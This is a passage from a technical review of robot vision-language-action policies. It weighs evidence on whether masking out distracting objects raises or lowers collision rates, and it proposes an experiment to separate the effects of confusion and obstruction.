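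Policies trained on little data seem to avoid almost none of the real obstacles in their way. *VLA-Stem* (2026) adds a small safety policy, trained in simulation, to keep a VLA's movements clear of obstacles. In its real-world tests of stowing and stacking, the VLA alone, fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task, collided in 73 to 100 percent of trials with a fixed or moving obstacle. Adding the safety policy lowered this to 20 to 40 percent. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, but a VLA that collides in at least 11 of them has little avoidance for a mask to remove.

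Household robots also hit things that no sensible mask would hide. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli and colleagues had eight robotics experts review 500 recordings of the policy that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR-1K challenge. Collisions were common, and nearly all of them involved something the robot wasn't handling at the time. The scenes were mostly uncluttered, and the objects it hit usually belonged to the task, such as the coffee machine that still needed its filter. A chosen set based on the instruction would include the coffee machine, so the robot would see it with or without a mask. The policy evidently did not learn to avoid such collisions from its demonstrations, which rarely contained any.

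The researchers then reran the two leading policies on 20 of the tasks and counted a violation whenever an object such as a chopping board fell or ended up more than 10 centimetres from where it had started. The two policies averaged 0.35 and 0.31 violations per task. When sorting vegetables, both averaged 1.9. More capable robots with the same habits would probably cause more violations, because these two policies often got stuck before they could knock anything over. Their average scores for partly completed tasks were only 0.256 and 0.192 out of 1.

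*InfraVLA* (2026) provides a small counterexample. It describes a navigation policy that uses a building's fixed cameras to find objects the robot can't see. The policy's fine-tuning demonstrations contained no obstacle avoidance, but in one trial it went around a blue bin to reach a traffic cone, and in another it passed between two warning signs to reach a plant. The developers attribute this to the policy's earlier training on other data. Two trials can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a policy fine-tuned without examples of avoidance may still have some avoidance to lose.

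### Fewer mistakes, fewer collisions

Advocates of masking can still argue that fewer mistaken reaches should mean fewer collisions. Song and colleagues list erratic paths and hesitation near distractors among the symptoms of confusion, so a confused robot doesn't simply move straight to the wrong object. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem with their collision filter. It can lift the gripper to heights that are rare in the training data, and the policy may then behave erratically.

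RoboPRO offers fairly clean evidence that confusion causes collisions. When Li and colleagues reworded instructions to refer to the target indirectly or mention other objects, the collision rates of π0 and π0.5 rose by 5 percentage points, and X-VLA's rose by 1. Rewording an instruction changes nothing on the table, so the extra collisions must have come from misunderstanding, except for any due to chance.

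Longer tasks show a similar pattern. π0.5 collided in 19 percent of episodes with a single skill and 32 percent of episodes that chained two to four. Successful episodes with a collision stayed at 9 percent of all episodes, while failed episodes with a collision rose from 10 to 23 percent. Li and colleagues think that small errors accumulate until the scene no longer resembles the training data, and the policy then fails both to complete the task and to avoid collisions. But failed episodes may also last longer, giving the arm more time to hit something, so confusion may not explain all the collisions.

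The best-known attempt to reduce both problems at once edits the training images. Pakdamansavoji, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery*, started with real demonstrations on tables that held eight distractors. For each demonstration they made several edited copies:

- In some copies, software erased distractors along with their shadows and filled the gaps by inpainting.
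- In others, it kept a distractor's shape and changed its colour or texture.
- In the rest, an image generator replaced a distractor with a different household object.

The target and the recorded movement stayed the same in these copies. The researchers fine-tuned π0 on them, then ran it on ordinary camera images, so NICE hides nothing from the robot while it works. They compared four versions of the policy, each in 216 real trials with 0 to 16 distractors. All four learned from tidy demonstrations, and three also received additional data. The researchers counted any contact between the arm and a distractor as a collision.

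| Additional training data | Success | Collision rate | Reached for the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 38% | 34% |
| Real demonstrations with eight distractors | 53% | 22% | 16% |
| Real demonstrations at several levels of clutter | 65% | 27% | 14% |
| Edited copies (NICE) | 64% | 15% | 10% |

Compared with tidy demonstrations alone, NICE cut the collision rate from 38 to 15 percent and the rate of mistaken reaches from 34 to 10 percent. With this many trials, those drops are too large to be due to chance. The 7-point advantage over the unedited eight-distractor data is less certain because it amounts to about 15 of 216 trials. NICE also supplied more training examples than that dataset, so quantity may have helped as well as variety.

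The robot couldn't have learned new detours from the edits, because every edited copy kept the original movement. In some copies the obstacle had been removed, but the arm still went around its former position. If collisions still decreased, the most likely reason is that the robot made fewer mistaken reaches. That supports the advocates' reasoning, but the people who recorded the cluttered demonstrations presumably steered around the objects, so the policy also had some avoidance to imitate.

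The two measures don't always improve together, however. The policy trained on several levels of clutter reached for the wrong object slightly less often than the one trained on eight distractors, but it hit things slightly more often. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. When the task was to put one object on another, the same data raised success from 44 to 58 percent and collisions from 39 to 54 percent. A robot that picks up the right object more often also carries it through the clutter more often, which gives it more chances to hit something.

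*Distracted Robot* reports real-arm results for π0 before and after training on several levels of clutter. They match the NICE figures exactly, and the two teams overlap, so both papers probably report the same trials and shouldn't count as independent support. But *Distracted Robot* also gives the collision-free success rate, which rose from 33 to 48 percent. The same subtraction as before shows that the training reduced collisions only in failed trials. Failed trials with a collision fell from 24 to 10 percent of all trials, while successful trials with a collision rose from 14 to 17 percent.

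A mask could well produce the same split, because it also reduces mistaken reaches. *MOSAIC* reports extra collisions even in a system that points out the chosen objects and hides nothing. After π0.5 was trained to outline only the target and the destination, its success rate in RoboPRO's cluttered scenes didn't change, but its collision rate rose by 3.4 percentage points. The paper attributes the full system's extra collisions to its attempting more tasks, but that explanation is less convincing for this version, which completed no more than before. The outlines may have drawn the policy's attention away from the other objects. The extra round of training could also have caused the change.

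In clean scenes, where little stood in the robot's way, the full system raised success from 65.2 to 74.9 percent under altered lighting and a blurred, shaky image. The collision rate fell slightly, from 6.6 to 6.2.

A simple calculation combines the two effects. Let q be the share of trials in which the unmasked policy heads for the wrong object, w its collision rate in those trials and r its collision rate in the others. Let b be the collision rate of the same policy with a mask that always selects the right objects. Masking lowers the overall collision rate when

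b < q · w + (1 − q) · r.

The difference between b and r is the increase in collision rate from not seeing the obstacles. As an invented example, suppose a policy heads for the wrong object in 30 percent of trials, and hits something in 80 percent of those trials and 20 percent of the rest. Its overall collision rate is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 38 percent. If a mask stops all the wrong reaches but raises the collision rate of correct ones from 20 to 30 percent, the overall rate falls to 30 percent. If a better policy heads for the wrong object in only 5 percent of trials, its unmasked rate is 23 percent, and a mask with the same effect raises it to 30 percent.

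A mask therefore helps less as policies get better at finding their targets, and does more harm as they get better at avoiding obstacles. Nobody has measured b and r for the same policy.

### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to have run the same policy with and without a mask and counted how often it hit the objects the mask hid. Several studies include part of this comparison.

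| Study | Comparison | Obstacles deliberately in the path | Collisions counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Same policy, with and without inpainting | No | No |
| Qi and Yang | Separately trained policies, masked and unmasked | Yes | No |
| Li, Feng and colleagues, Lan-o3dp | Masked policy, with and without obstacle guidance | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, ObstaDiff | Six policies, all with the plants visible | Yes | Yes |
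| *MOSAIC* | Same base policy, with and without added outlines | Yes | Yes |
| Pakdamansavoji and colleagues, NICE | Edited and unedited training images | No | Yes |

Song and colleagues came closest in design. They ran the same policy on the same random seeds with CGVD on and off, and their plots of results by number of distractors cover 19,200 episodes. A simulator can record every contact, but their protocol specified only the success rate.

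Qi and Yang used the right kind of obstacle, and their policy with masked 3D points nearly always failed when it was present. But they did not report a collision rate, and the mask was not the only difference between the policies, because the unmasked policy received an image instead of 3D points.

In Lan-o3dp, a masked robot hit every obstacle when its guidance was off. An unmasked policy might have collided nearly as often in the same layouts, as π0.5 did on SafeLIBERO. The tasks, robots and policies were all different, so subtracting one collision rate from the other would not be meaningful.

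Some engineers have guarded against this danger without waiting for it to be measured. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) describes a robot that uses a world model to predict the result of each candidate plan. Unfamiliar objects distort the predictions, so the software first removes them from the image by inpainting. It then pastes the objects back into the predicted images and rejects any plan in which the robot passes through one. The paper acknowledges that a prediction made without an object can show the gripper moving straight through it. The check is a sensible precaution, but the possibility of a collision doesn't tell us how many more objects a robot would break because of masking.

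Both sides therefore go beyond the measurements in their claims about collisions. Researchers have measured higher success with masks, frequent collisions without them, and fewer collisions after training that reduced confusion. One side infers that masks would add collisions by removing avoidance, based on Qi and Yang's success rates and the reasoning that masks hide information the robot could use to avoid obstacles. The other infers from NICE and similar studies that masks would prevent collisions by reducing confusion, but in those studies the robot could still see every obstacle.

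An experiment could separate the effects by varying what the policy sees and what is physically there independently of each other.

| | Object physically present | Object physically absent |
|---|---|---|
| Object visible to the policy | Ordinary clutter: confusion and obstruction | Confusion alone |
| Object hidden from the policy | Obstruction without sight | Clean table |

A simulator can control whether an object is visible separately from whether it is solid, which gives four conditions. Comparing success and collisions with a solid object visible and then hidden shows the effect of a perfect mask. Comparing a visible object that is solid with one that isn't shows the effect of obstruction on a policy that can see. StageCraft, from Pangaonkar and colleagues, moves a scene towards the condition where the object is neither visible nor solid, so its gain in success combines relief from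 confusion and obstruction.

The obstacles would have to stand in the swept volume, as in RoboPRO, or most trials would not test avoidance. The researchers would also need at least two versions of the policy, one trained on tidy tables and one on demonstrations that go around obstacles, because only the second is likely to have learned much avoidance that masking could remove. They should count collisions with the simulator or human observers. When Guru and colleagues asked vision-language models to classify their recorded trials, Gemini 3.1 recognised 1 of the 26 clutter collisions and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 recognised 3, though newer models may do better.
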